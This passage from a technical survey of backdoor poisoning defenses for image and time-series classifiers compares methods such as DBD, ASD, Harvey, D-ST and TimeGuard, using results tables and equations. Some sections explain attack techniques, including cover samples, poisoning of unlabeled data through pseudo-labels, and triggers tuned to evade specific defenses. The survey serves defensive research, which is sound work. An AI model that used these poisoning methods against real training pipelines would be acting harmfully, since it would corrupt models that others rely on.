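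| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 100% / 95.5% | 100% / 96.0% | 100% / 94.6% | 100% / 97.1% | 100% / 95.7% |
| GTSRB, WideResNet-16-1 | 99.9% / 91.0% | 99.1% / 90.3% | 100% / 67.5% | 100% / 68.3% | 97.3% / 67.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 100% / 99.5% | 100% / 97.3% | 99.9% / 89.5% | 99.8% / 96.0% | 99.5% / 95.5% |

Poisoned samples made up at most 0.32% of the final clean set in any of these tests. In the BadNets test with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Harvey discarded only about 4,000 clean images along with the 5,000 poisoned ones, while DBD discards at least 20,000 correct labels at this poisoning rate.

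Zhao and Wressnegger summarize these results with the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of poisoned samples caught, but this exaggerates DBD's disadvantage. DBD discards half of a dataset that is 10% poisoned, so its precision cannot exceed 20% and its F1 score cannot exceed 33%, even if it catches every poisoned sample. The amount of poison left in the clean pool is a fairer comparison, and Harvey does far better on that too.

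It still has little margin for error in some cases. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, it missed 73 WaNet images (1.5%). Those images did not create a working backdoor, but Turner and colleagues needed only about 75 stamped and relabeled images to create one.

### When poison is not learned first

Recent work supports the idea that backdoors are easy to learn. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a two-layer branch alongside a WideResNet and averaged their outputs. During the first epochs, the small branch had lower clean accuracy than the main network but a higher attack success rate under all five attacks they tried. They explain that poisoned images share a pattern that a few neurons can link to the target label. But they warn that a small branch may fail to learn a complex trigger early on, which leaves the main network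 to learn it.

Wu and colleagues confirmed in BackdoorBench that networks learn poisoned samples faster than clean ones in most cases. Under BadNets, however, the loss sometimes fell more slowly on poisoned samples, though the attack still succeeded in the end. They suspect that random image alterations during training damage BadNets' small trigger patch. Li and colleagues had turned these alterations off while isolating poisoned samples, which may be why BadNets looked so easy to learn in their plots.

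Whether ABL isolates the right images also depends on how much of the training set is poisoned. Wu and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 against the label-consistent attack, a clean-label attack. When 10% of the whole training set was poisoned, all 500 images that ABL isolated were poisoned, but at 5% none were. At 5%, ABL would therefore have unlearned 500 clean images and left the backdoor in place.

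An attacker can also slow down the learning of the backdoor. In *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Guo, Pintor and colleagues (2025) studied cover samples, which are images that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. A frog image stamped with the trigger but still labeled "frog" trains the network to ignore the trigger, which counteracts poisoned samples, such as stamped frogs labeled "cat", that train it to rely on the trigger. With cover samples in the data, the network fitted the clean samples first, and the poisoned ones no longer stood out clearly in feature space.

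This could defeat Harvey at its first split. If clean samples have the lowest losses, the first poisoned set will contain a smaller share of poisoned samples than the full dataset, and each further round may strengthen the wrong model. Zhao and Wressnegger did not test cover samples of this kind. Their adaptive attack filled part of the dataset with copies of a single clean image, which are also very easy to learn. Harvey discarded more clean images as a result, but at most 0.51% of its clean set was poisoned.

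Guo and colleagues use both rules. Their defense treats a sample as clean only if its features are closest to the average for its labeled class, which works when the network learns clean data first. It also makes the network unlearn samples whose features are far from those of known clean images, which works when the network learns the poison first. The defense needs ten verified clean images per class, whereas DBD, ABL and Harvey need none.

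## Training on suspicious samples as unlabeled data

Any split that keeps poison out of the clean pool also keeps out many correctly labeled images, and the defender has to decide what to do with them. DBD, ASD and several later defenses keep every suspicious image but ignore its label. Write $\mathcal{D}_C$ for the clean pool and $\mathcal{D}_P$ for the suspicious pool, which together make up the training set. The network's parameters $\theta$ then minimize

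$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}_C} \mathcal{L}_s(x,y;\theta) + \lambda \sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}_P} \mathcal{L}_u(x;\theta)$$

The supervised loss $\mathcal{L}_s$ compares the prediction with the given label. The unsupervised loss $\mathcal{L}_u$, weighted by the constant $\lambda$, depends only on the image and usually compares the prediction with a pseudo-label. For a fixed split, an attacker could change every label in the suspicious pool without changing either loss. False labels can therefore do harm only by entering the clean pool or by influencing the split.

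### Deleting, unlearning and dropping the label

The defender could also delete the suspicious samples, as Harvey does, or unlearn them, as ABL does with the few it isolates. The choice matters because the suspicious pool contains both poisoned samples and difficult clean ones:

| Treatment | Stamped frog labeled "cat" | Difficult clean frog labeled "frog" |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | Has no effect on the model | Has no effect on the model |
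| Unlearn | Pushes the model away from "cat" | Pushes the model away from "frog" |
| Drop the label | Teaches the model's own guess | Teaches the model's own guess |

Deleting the suspicious samples does little harm when the split is accurate, but a defender who distrusts half of the dataset, as in DBD, would throw away mostly clean images. Unlearning them acts directly on the backdoor but does the most damage when the split is wrong. Gao and colleagues found that ABL's clean accuracy under WaNet was 84.1%, compared with 93.6% without a defense, and they attribute the drop to ABL unlearning some clean samples.

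Unlearning can harm the model even when the data is split well into trusted and suspected samples. In *Effective Backdoor Defense by Exploiting Sensitivity of Poisoned Samples* (2022), Chen, Wu and Wang tried to repair backdoored CIFAR-10 networks over 20 epochs. Unlearning the suspected samples removed the backdoor, but clean accuracy kept falling. Training only on trusted samples preserved accuracy but barely weakened the backdoor. Alternating the two, one epoch at a time, gave an average of 92.42% clean accuracy and 0.31% attack success over seven attacks.

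*Backdoor Defense via Enhanced Splitting and Trap Isolation* (2025) relabels suspicious samples instead of treating them as unlabeled. It moves them into an extra "trap" class, so that the model assigns triggered images to that class instead of the target class.

### Pseudo-labels from a backdoored model

Dropping the labels of suspicious samples helps only if the model's guesses are better than those labels. Pal, Wang and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding How Self-training Tolerates Data Backdoor Poisoning* (2023), tested what happens when the model that guesses the labels, called the teacher, already has a backdoor. They treated 10,000 CIFAR-10 images as labeled, poisoned 10% of them with a BadNets patch, and trained a VGG-16 teacher on the full 10,000. The teacher had 81.45% clean accuracy and a 100% attack success rate.

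The teacher then assigned pseudo-labels, and Pal and colleagues retrained it on its most confident predictions, using more of them in each round. They then trained a new network from scratch on the pseudo-labeled images. They did not use the original labels after the teacher's first training.

| Images given pseudo-labels | Poison among the 40,000 unlabeled images | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
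|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabeled only | None | 80.06% | 0.81% |
| Unlabeled only | 10% | 72.22% | 100% |
| All 50,000 | None | 81.25% | 99.98% |
| All 50,000 | 10% | 76.45% | 99.98% |

The low attack success in the first row is unsurprising, since the final network trained on no triggered images. In the other rows, the teacher most likely recognized the trigger and gave the target label to images containing it, which restored the attacker's false labels. In the third row, the attack needed only 1,000 triggered images among 50,000.

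Pal and colleagues then tried to disable the trigger before the teacher predicted labels. They cropped each originally labeled image to a random half and flipped it upside down, but left the unlabeled images unchanged to limit the loss of accuracy. With 1% of the unlabeled images poisoned, attack success fell to 2.40% for a gray patch and 4.98% for a colored one. With 10% poisoned, attack success was still 75.02% for the gray patch and 50.90% for the colored one. Clean accuracy fell to between 70% and 74% in all four tests.

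Their other remedy used a SimCLR encoder. They sorted its features into ten clusters and gave each cluster the most common label among its labeled images. These guessed labels replaced the teacher's in the first round. Attack success fell to 0.92%, and clean accuracy was 71.95%. They tested this on only one attack, the gray patch.

The start of training is therefore critical. DBD uses its label-free encoder to avoid starting with a backdoored model. *The Victim and The Beneficiary* (2024) describes a more general precaution of gradually raising the weight of the unlabeled loss, because early pseudo-labels are poor. This limits the harm from random mistakes, but a backdoored model keeps mislabeling triggered images even as its accuracy improves.

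### ASD's slow start

ASD has no self-supervised pretraining. It starts with a randomly initialized network and ten images per class that the defender knows to be clean, called seeds. On CIFAR-10, it trains for 120 epochs with MixMatch and makes the pools again at every epoch:

1. **Epochs 1 to 60.** The clean pool starts with the 100 seeds. Every five epochs, ASD makes room for ten more samples per class and fills the places with the samples of that label that have the lowest loss. By the end, the pool holds about 1,200 images, or 2.4% of the dataset.
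2. **Epochs 61 to 90.** ASD ranks the whole dataset by loss, regardless of label, and puts the lowest half in the clean pool.
3. **Epochs 91 to 120.** ASD replaces low-loss selection with the meta-split, which again selects half of the dataset.

The loss is symmetric cross-entropy, as in DBD. Selecting samples class by class during the warm-up keeps easy classes from filling the small pool. When Gao and colleagues ranked all classes together from the start, clean accuracy collapsed.

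Once the pool is large, the same quotas would help the attacker. Suppose an attacker stamps a trigger on 10,000 images from other classes and labels them "cat", a poisoning rate of 20%. Now 15,000 images have that label, but only 5,000 show cats. A defender who keeps half of the samples with each label must keep 7,500 images labeled "cat", and at least 2,500 of them will be poisoned. Ranking the whole dataset together avoids this. When Gao and colleagues kept the class-by-class rule in the second stage, the BadNets attack defeated the defense at this poisoning rate.

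### The meta-split

After the second stage, most clean samples have a loss near zero, but difficult clean images still have losses as high as those of poisoned samples. The meta-split separates them by how quickly a network can learn them. ASD copies the current model and trains the copy for one epoch on the entire dataset, with every given label, including the false ones. If $\theta'$ denotes the copy's parameters after that epoch, ASD ranks each sample by

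$$\Delta\ell(x,y) = \ell(x,y;\theta) - \ell(x,y;\theta')$$

and admits the half with the smallest values. It then discards the copy, so this training on false labels does not change the model itself.

Take four invented samples and the symmetric cross-entropy settings used earlier ($\alpha = 0.1$, $\beta = 1$, $C = 11.51$). Here $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the sample's label:

| Sample | $p$ before | $p$ after | Loss before | Loss after | Fall in loss |
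|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary frog | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Partly learned frog | 0.50 | 0.75 | 5.82 | 2.91 | 2.92 |
| Difficult frog | 0.10 | 0.15 | 10.59 | 9.97 | 0.62 |
| Stamped frog labeled "cat" | 0.02 | 0.98 | 11.67 | 0.23 | 11.44 |

Low-loss selection would keep the ordinary frog and the partly learned one, whereas the meta-split keeps the ordinary frog and the difficult one. The meta-split's choice is better because the model can probably guess the partly learned frog's class without its label, but would probably guess the difficult frog's class wrong.

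The ranking works only if the model has not yet learned the trigger. In a backdoored model, the loss on the frog image stamped with the trigger would already be close to zero and could hardly fall further, so the meta-split would admit the image as clean. The meta-split therefore cannot correct for a warm-up in which the model learned the trigger.

The copy also has to learn the poison without learning the difficult images. When Gao and colleagues trained it for more epochs, clean accuracy fell because the copy learned those images too. When they updated every layer of the copy at a 1% poisoning rate, the losses of clean and poisoned samples fell by more similar amounts, and the model learned the backdoor. The paper's main text gives the default settings as the Adam optimizer with updates to the last three layers, but its appendix gives them as stochastic gradient descent with updates to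 the head and half of the encoder's layers.

### Results on three datasets

Gao and colleagues tested ASD with a ResNet-18 against BadNets, Blend, WaNet, the input-aware attack, the label-consistent attack and Refool, whose trigger looks like a reflection in glass. Each attack poisoned 5% of the training set, except the label-consistent attack, which altered 25% of the target class. Each cell gives average clean accuracy, then average attack success.

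| Defense | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% / 99.4% | 97.4% / 99.9% | 80.0% / 90.1% |
| NAD | 83.5% / 5.3% | 80.5% / 22.1% | 64.0% / 1.5% |
| ABL | 88.7% / 2.1% | 95.9% / 0.6% | 80.2% / 0.5% |
| DBD | 91.5% / 17.0% | 90.8% / 33.4% | 82.0% / 18.4% |
| ASD | 93.3% / 1.1% | 97.0% / 0.1% | 82.7% / 0.3% |

The attack success rate against ASD never exceeded 1.7% in the 18 tests. Against DBD, it was below 1% in 13 tests, 9.8% in one and about 100% in the other four. One of those four failures was against Blend on the ImageNet subset, where Huang and colleagues had measured 0.16%.

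ASD had an advantage in this comparison because it uses clean seeds, which DBD and ABL do not. ABL also had an advantage, because Gao and colleagues searched for its best settings against each attack. ASD loses some accuracy when there is no attack, reaching 93.8% on unpoisoned CIFAR-10.

Gao and colleagues also tracked poisoned samples in the clean pool under the input-aware attack on CIFAR-10. Their "split rate" of poisoned samples peaked at 9.2% for DBD and 1.1% for ASD, but they do not clearly state the denominator. If it is a 25,000-image pool, DBD's pool contained 2,300 of the 2,500 poisoned images at its peak, which would explain why the attack succeeded every time.

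At poisoning rates from 1% to 20%, ASD kept the attack success of BadNets, Blend and WaNet at or below 3.9%. Blend and WaNet succeeded most often at the 1% rate, which fits the meta-split's trouble with rare triggers. Attack success stayed at or below 2.8% when MixMatch was replaced with UDA or ReMixMatch, two other semi-supervised methods, though clean accuracy fell by one to two points in most tests. The defense therefore does not depend on MixMatch's specific use of unlabeled images.

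### What each stage contributes

Gao and colleagues removed the stages one at a time and tested the defense against BadNets, Blend and WaNet at a 20% poisoning rate. Without the warm-up, the split between the two pools was close to random and the defense failed. Without the second stage, clean accuracy was lower and attack success was higher.

Without the meta-split, clean accuracy reached only about 80%. This result probably overstates the meta-split's usual benefit, since Gao and colleagues elsewhere describe the accuracy gap after the first two stages as small. At a 20% poisoning rate, more of the dataset is unusable, which may make the difficult clean images more important.

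The warm-up also has to be slow. When Gao and colleagues enlarged the clean pool faster, accuracy rose sooner, but many poisoned samples entered the pool and the defense failed, especially against WaNet and the label-consistent attack. The later split is less sensitive to the share of samples used, and ASD kept clean accuracy above 90% and attack success below 5% at every share they tried.

The meta-split also works outside ASD. Gao and colleagues added it to DBD after ten epochs of DBD's final stage, which shortened that stage from 190 epochs to 25. Clean accuracy stayed above 91% and the attack success rate stayed below 4% for all four attacks they tried.

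### How clean the seeds must be

The 100 seeds are a small requirement compared with the 2,500 clean images that NAD used, but ASD depends on them. The table shows attack success on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of seeds, and with poisoned samples among the usual 100:

| Attack | 10 clean seeds | 50 clean seeds | 100 clean seeds | 100 seeds, 3 poisoned | 100 seeds, 4 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
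| BadNets | 0% | 4.8% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Blend | 99.1% | 10.4% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 99.9% |
| WaNet | 99.7% | 6.2% | 1.7% | 4.1% | 5.4% |
| Label-consistent | 3.6% | 2.4% | 0.9% | 1.5% | 98.9% |

Adding one more poisoned seed took the Blend attack from complete failure to complete success. This is consistent with a self-reinforcing process in which the model learns the trigger from the seeds, gives similar poisoned samples a low loss, and then accepts their labels.

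A defender has to check any seeds drawn from the poisoned dataset. In a 5% dirty-label attack that targets "cat", a third of the images with that label are poisoned. Ten of them drawn at random would include about three poisoned images on average, and 44% of the time they would include four or more. A person could easily reject a frog labeled "cat", but the label-consistent attack poisons images whose labels are correct. If it alters a quarter of the target class, ten random images from that class would include at least four poisoned ones 22% of the time.

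Gao and colleagues also tried taking the seeds from another dataset. They trained a model for ten epochs with 100 clean ImageNet images as labeled data and all the poisoned CIFAR-10 images as unlabeled data. They then froze the encoder, trained the head for one epoch on all the CIFAR-10 labels, and started ASD from that model. Clean accuracy rose from about 52% at the start to between 92.1% and 92.9%, and the attack success rate ended between 2.4% and 3.5%.

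This version trains a head on the whole poisoned dataset, the step that Gao and colleagues blame for DBD's failures, but for one epoch instead of ten. Attack success after that step was about 9% to 10%. The result suggests that whether the step is dangerous depends on the encoder and on how long the head trains.

Later defenses try to remove the need for seeds. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-perspective Splitting Defense*, argue that privacy concerns and scarce data make clean subsets hard to obtain. They describe their method, BSD, as selecting clean samples with two separate rules, one based on loss statistics and the other on open-set recognition, a technique for spotting inputs that belong to none of the known classes. He and Ling (2026), in *Backdoor defense via self-supervised learning and dataset splitting*, return to self-supervised pretraining and combine it with pools that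 change during training.

### Triggers designed against ASD

Gao and colleagues designed two adaptive attacks, both with triggers optimized on a surrogate model. One targets the meta-split with the small-gradient trigger that defeated DBD, because a small gradient should mean a small fall in loss. With the trigger limited to changes of 8, 16 or 32 brightness levels, the attack's success rate was at least 99.4% against ABL and at most 1.4% against ASD.

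The other attack targets the pseudo-labels. It looks for a trigger $t$ that moves the average features of the $N$ poisoned images close to those of the $M$ clean images in the target class:

$$\min_t \left\| \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g(x_i+t) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} g(x_j) \right\|_2$$

Here $g$ is the surrogate model, and the attacker limits how much the trigger may change each pixel. If the trigger also worked on the defender's model, that model would itself predict the target label for stamped images. The attack success rate was 99.9% without a defense and 1.5% with ASD.

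Gao and colleagues attribute both results to poor transfer. A trigger that fits one surrogate may not fit the many states that ASD's model passes through as its pools change. But neither attack retrained its surrogate during the optimization, a step that Sun and colleagues used to make their trigger work on many encoders. Neither attack targeted the seeds or the early clean pool, which ASD's ablations show to be fragile. ASD's weak results against FLIP and GCB, which poison only labels, also suggest that an attacker can succeed without optimizing a trigger against ASD.

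### D-ST: suspicious images without pseudo-labels

Chen and colleagues also proposed a defense that trains on suspicious images but never gives them pseudo-labels. They call it D-ST, for distinguishment and secure training. It relies on the way a trigger dominates the features of a backdoored network. A stamped frog looks like the target class to such a network, but rotating the image can disable the trigger, and the features then move back toward those of frogs. A clean image's features move less. For an encoder $f_e$ and a transformation $\tau$, D-ST measures this movement as

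$$\Delta_{\text{trans}}(x) = \left\| f_e(x) - f_e(\tau(x)) \right\|_2^2$$

Chen and colleagues used a rotation and an affine distortion for $\tau$. The defense has four steps:

1. Train a network on all of the given labels for a few epochs, so that it learns the backdoor, and measure $\Delta_{\text{trans}}$ for every sample.
2. Treat the 20% of samples that move least as clean and the 5% that move most as poisoned. The other 75% are uncertain.
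3. Train a new encoder by semi-supervised contrastive learning. For poisoned and uncertain images, the loss only makes two views of the same image similar. For clean images, it also pulls together different images with the same label.
4. Train a head on the clean samples, while slightly raising its loss on the samples treated as poisoned.

On CIFAR-10, the head trains on 12,500 images, while the 37,500 uncertain ones affect only the encoder. The unlearning term has a weight of 0.001 because larger weights lowered clean accuracy.

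With 10% of the training set poisoned, D-ST averaged 91.66% clean accuracy and 1.21% attack success over seven attacks. Chen and colleagues also changed the labels available to the encoder while training the head in the same way:

| Labels used for the encoder | Mean clean accuracy | Highest attack success, five dirty-label attacks | SIG | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2% | 1.65% | 0.00% | 4.88% |
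| All | 94.0% | 0.73% | 99.77% | 98.34% |
| Clean pool only | 91.7% | 2.05% | 0.00% | 6.40% |

Using the trusted labels recovered most of the accuracy lost by training without labels. More surprisingly, dirty-label attacks failed even when the encoder had trained on every false label. Almost every attack succeeded against DBD with a supervised encoder, but DBD also uses that encoder to choose its clean pool, whereas D-ST had chosen its pool beforehand. For dirty-label attacks, keeping false labels away from the head may therefore matter more than keeping them away from the encoder, at least when the encoder stays frozen and the head also unlearns some of the poison.

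In a further test, Chen and colleagues trained an encoder with SimCLR and then a classifier on all of the poisoned labels. BadNets succeeded only 2.60% of the time, but Blend with the Hello Kitty picture succeeded 99.99% of the time. When the classifier used only selected samples, as in the table, Blend's success rate was 0.00%. The encoder's features evidently captured the picture, and whether it became a backdoor depended on which labels the classifier used.

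Huang and colleagues measured only 12.19% for Blend in a similar test. Their poisoning rate was 5%, half that of the other test, which may explain part of the gap. The gap weakens the claim that random image alterations make triggers unlearnable, and makes label selection more important.

D-ST's selection relies on the trigger failing when the image is rotated. It worked against Blend and the stripes of SIG, which both cover the whole image. But if rotation leaves the trigger intact, as with an overall shift in color, the features might change too little for D-ST to detect the poisoned sample.

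### Reliable pools for time series

The idea of two changing pools has spread beyond images. *TIMEGUARD* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) defends models that forecast several related series, or channels, such as readings from many traffic sensors. An attacker plants a pattern in some channels and follows it with false values that the model is meant to learn to predict. Nguyen and colleagues cite DBD and ASD as earlier defenses that decide whether to trust each sample as a whole. In the *TIMEGUARD* tests, the attacker altered only 30% of the channels, so rejecting a whole time window would discard mostly clean data.

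TimeGuard keeps a separate reliable pool for each channel. It fills the initial pool with windows that pass two tests. For the first, it trains a model to reconstruct the past from the future and keeps windows that the model reconstructs well, since the attacker's pattern links past to future but not the reverse. The second test keeps windows that differ from their nearest neighbors, because poisoned windows tend to resemble each other. TimeGuard then expands the pool to at most half of the data, choosing low-loss windows from those that still differ from their neighbors.

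Nguyen and colleagues tested TimeGuard against an attack called BackTime on the traffic dataset PEMS03. They measured the average gap between the model's forecasts on triggered inputs and the attacker's desired values, so a larger gap means a weaker attack. TimeGuard raised the gap from 14.2 to 39.3, while the error on clean inputs rose only from 17.6 to 18.0. When they selected windows by loss alone during the expansion, the gap fell to 22.9 and the clean error rose to 20.1. When they judged whole windows instead of single channels, the gap was 14.9, close to the 14.2 measured with no defense.

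TimeGuard uses the pools but doesn't train on unreliable data as unlabeled samples. It leaves that data out of the loss until it is selected later, which amounts to temporary deletion. Nguyen and colleagues left DBD and ASD out of their experiments because self-supervised and semi-supervised methods for forecasting still depend on the model's architecture.

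## Backdoors planted through pseudo-labels

When DBD or ASD discards a false label, the image and its trigger stay in the training data. The pseudo-label the model then gives the image determines whether it can still do harm. The backdoored teacher that Pal and colleagues tested gave triggered images the target label, but it had learned the backdoor from poisoned labels. Other attacks plant a backdoor even when every label the model receives is correct.

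### One update, two outcomes

FixMatch, a semi-supervised method that many of these attacks target, makes a lightly altered copy and a strongly altered copy of each unlabeled image. If the model gives some class a probability above 95% on the light copy, that class becomes the pseudo-label, and the model trains to predict it on the strong copy. Otherwise the image has no effect in that step.

Suppose the head is a single linear layer, and one of the encoder's features, $s$, is 1 when the strong copy shows the trigger and 0 when it does not. Let $w_k$ be the weight from this feature to the score of class $k$. With cross-entropy and a learning rate $\eta$, one step changes that weight by

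$$\Delta w_k = \eta\, s\,(q_k - p_k)$$

where $q_k$ is 1 for the pseudo-label and 0 for other classes, and $p_k$ is the model's probability for class $k$ on the strong copy. Take two invented images in an attack on the class "cat":

| | Triggered dog, false label "cat" discarded | Triggered image that the model reads as a cat |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-label from the light copy | Dog | Cat |
| Prediction on the strong copy | 80% dog, 10% cat | 30% dog, 60% cat |
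| Change in trigger's weight for "cat" | $-0.10\,\eta$ | $+0.40\,\eta$ |
| Change in trigger's weight for "dog" | $+0.20\,\eta$ | $-0.30\,\eta$ |

The triggered dog image weakens the link between the trigger and "cat", but it also slightly links the trigger to "dog". In a dirty-label attack, the triggered images come from nine classes, and each image links the trigger to its own class. If the model spreads its errors evenly, these effects nearly cancel, leaving a small push away from "cat", and the model learns to ignore the trigger.

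The image that the model classifies as a cat can do harm without a false label. It may be a real cat, as in a clean-label attack, or a dog that a partly backdoored model already misclassifies as a cat. In both cases, the update strengthens the attacker's association. If the random alterations remove the trigger from the strong copy, $s$ is 0 and the weight does not change, so the attacker also needs a trigger that survives the alterations.

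### Carlini's attack on a single image

*Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) introduced the first poisoning attack on the unlabeled data of a semi-supervised learner. The attack makes the model misclassify one image chosen in advance, so it is not a backdoor. The attacker adds a chain of unlabeled images that change gradually from a labeled image of the target class into the chosen image. The model labels the start of the chain correctly, then gives each neighboring image the same label until the label reaches the chosen image. In one run, the model had learned the start of the chain after ten epochs and began to misclassify the chosen image around epoch 80.

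With 40 labeled CIFAR-10 images and 0.1% of the unlabeled data poisoned, the attack worked in seven of eight trials on FixMatch and five of eight on MixMatch. With 4,000 labels, it still worked seven times on FixMatch but only once on MixMatch. Carlini also found that more accurate learning methods were easier to attack, perhaps because they extract more from unlabeled data.

### Why the poison has to come from the target class

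A backdoor has to work on almost any image with the trigger, which is harder than changing one prediction. In *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2022) began by trying existing attacks. Their attacker could add unlabeled images but could not tamper with the labeled ones, whose labels were all correct.

Dirty-label attacks with a fixed trigger failed completely because the attacker's labels had been removed and the model's pseudo-labels linked the trigger to many classes, as with the triggered dog above. An earlier attack called DeHiB adds a small adversarial perturbation, a change to the pixels calculated to mislead a classifier, which is intended to make the model assign the target pseudo-label. The random alterations disrupted this perturbation. When the attacker could not see the labeled data, DeHiB succeeded at most 2.3% of the time on CIFAR-10.

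An attacker can get poisoned images pseudo-labeled as the target class by using images that already belong to it, because an accurate model labels a cat as a cat. But adding a small patch to those images succeeded at most 15.3% of the time on CIFAR-10, since the alterations often cropped or covered the patch. The label-consistent attack succeeded at most 1.1% of the time. It makes cats hard to recognize, which helps when the label "cat" is fixed but makes a model that has to predict the label less likely to choose "cat".

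Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore poisoned images of the target class by covering each one with a faint repeating pattern. On CIFAR-10, they poisoned 100 images, or 0.2% of the training set and 2% of the target class. For UDA, they poisoned half as many. MixMatch had 4,000 labeled images and the other methods had 100. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), STL-10 (designed for semi-supervised learning), and CIFAR-100.

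| Method | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 96.8% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 92.8% |
| ReMixMatch | 84.3% | 51.1% | 82.2% | 97.1% |
| UDA | 81.5% | 95.5% | 57.1% | not tested |
| FixMatch | 88.1% | 97.1% | 92.4% | 91.8% |
| FlexMatch | 87.9% | 50.1% | 49.8% | not tested |

Clean accuracy fell by no more than 1.5 points. MixMatch, which DBD and ASD both use, was the most vulnerable of the five methods on CIFAR-10, even though it had 40 times as many labels as the others.

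The order of events during training supports the explanation. The poisoned images first received the target class as their pseudo-label, and attack success rose some time later. The attack also in effect relies on the model classifying clean images well, and it was usually weaker against classes that the model recognized poorly. With FixMatch, the model correctly classified only 72% and 65% of clean test images in two of the CIFAR-10 classes, and attacks on those classes succeeded less often.

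### A tipping point in the pseudo-labels

Connor and Emanuele (2022), in *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning*, studied what happens when the poisoned images are harder to recognize. They trained FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels and poisoned 500 unlabeled images of the target class (1% of the whole set and 10% of the class). They put a conspicuous trigger in all four corners of each poisoned image and made the images harder to recognize by adding adversarial perturbations or blending in pictures of other classes. The best average attack success rate was 96.9%.

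The strength of the alteration mattered a great deal. With perturbations, average attack success over five target classes was:

| Perturbation | Supervised training, correct labels | FixMatch, no labels on the poison |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 73.7% |
| Moderate | 82.6% | 93.6% |
| Strong | Higher still | Attack fails |

Up to a moderate perturbation strength, the attack worked better when the poisoned images were unlabeled. According to Connor and Emanuele, the attack requires most of the poisoned images to receive the target class as their pseudo-label, and some to be confusing enough that the model benefits from using the trigger. Strong perturbations scatter the pseudo-labels over many classes, so the model ignores the trigger.

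The update formula gives the same result. If the model already assigns a 99% probability to "cat" for a triggered image, the trigger's weight for "cat" grows by only $0.01\,\eta$. At 60%, it grows 40 times as much. A triggered image that the model classifies as a dog reduces this weight.

During training, attack success stayed low for many steps and then rose abruptly. At about the same time, the model began assigning the target pseudo-label to nearly all of the poisoned images, including some it had confidently assigned to other classes. A poisoned image can therefore weaken the backdoor early in training but strengthen it later.

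The two papers differ on some requirements. Shejwalkar and colleagues concluded that a trigger should span the whole image, but Connor and Emanuele reached 94.5% with an 8×8-pixel patch in one corner, a sixteenth of the image. A 4×4 patch reached only 1.37%. They also succeeded with a kind of perturbation that had failed in the label-consistent attack. The number of poisoned images may explain this, since Connor and Emanuele's attack failed when they poisoned less than 0.6% of the whole set, and 0.6% is three times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues used.

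### Defenses for ordinary semi-supervised training

*Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (Wang, Geng et al., 2025) presents a defense meant to stop the association from forming early in training. The defense blurs the images and at first replaces pseudo-labels with complementary labels, which name classes an image does *not* belong to. A model takes longer to associate a trigger with the target class "cat" when the labels say that triggered images are not dogs, frogs or ships than when they say the images are cats. Later, the defense mixes unlabeled images with trusted labeled ones, which associates any trigger with many classes.

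The defense cut average attack success from 84.7% to 1.8% in the paper's tests. Against the repeating pattern on CIFAR-10, complementary labels alone reduced attack success on FixMatch from 93.8% to 1.2%, but clean accuracy fell from 94.2% to 86.4%. With all three parts of the defense, attack success was 2.5% and clean accuracy was 93.4%. On CIFAR-100, the full defense lowered clean accuracy by almost six points, despite the paper's claim that it sacrifices none.

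Other defenses clean or screen the unlabeled images. *Defending Against Repetitive Backdoor Attacks on Semi-supervised Learning* (2024) disturbs their fine detail, where repeating triggers tend to lie. *Trojaning semi-supervised learning model via poisoning wild images on the web* (2023) describes DePuD, a detector that uses heavy regularization to expose suspicious unlabeled images. Blurring and similar filters would probably work less well against a trigger made of broad color changes. Attacks also extend beyond semi-supervised training. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) poisons models that group images without using any true labels.

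### When the clean pool is contaminated

In DBD and ASD, falsely labeled images that get into the clean pool can spread the backdoor in two ways. Low-loss selection may add more such images to the pool, as probably happened with ASD's poisoned seeds. The model may also assign the target pseudo-label to triggered images in the suspicious pool, which restores the attacker's labels even if selection never moves those images to the clean pool. The suspicious pool is therefore safe only if the model is clean when it starts assigning pseudo-labels.

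Zhao and Wressnegger measured how much poison DBD left in its clean pool on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, and how often each attack then succeeded. In a separate experiment, they split the data with Harvey, which is far more accurate than DBD, and trained with MixMatch on both pools, so almost all of the poisoned images served as unlabeled data.

| Attack | Poison in DBD's clean pool | Attack success, DBD | Attack success, Harvey's split with MixMatch |
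|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 2.8% | 15.3% | 0.48% |
| BadNets | 2.9% | 14.7% | 0.07% |
| Trojan | 8.9% | 100.0% | not tested |
| Input-aware | 11.6% | 83.2% | 0.16% |
| Blend | 11.6% | 99.9% | 0.22% |

The last column is the best evidence that dirty-label poison becomes harmless once its labels are removed and the model is clean. Attack success was even lower than when Zhao and Wressnegger deleted the suspicious images. This fits the idea that triggered images with correct pseudo-labels train the model to ignore the trigger.

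About 500 of the 5,000 poisoned images in these tests belonged to the target class. Connor and Emanuele planted a backdoor with the same number. The result probably differed here because some 4,500 other triggered images received pseudo-labels from the other nine classes and counteracted those 500.

DBD's results are harder to interpret because when a tenth of the clean pool is poisoned, the false labels alone can plant a backdoor, so the table does not show how much the pseudo-labels added. The amount of poison also does not fully determine the outcome. With a smaller network, WaNet samples made up 8.5% of DBD's clean pool, but the attack succeeded only 8.9% of the time.

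### From trusted labels to a poisoned dataset

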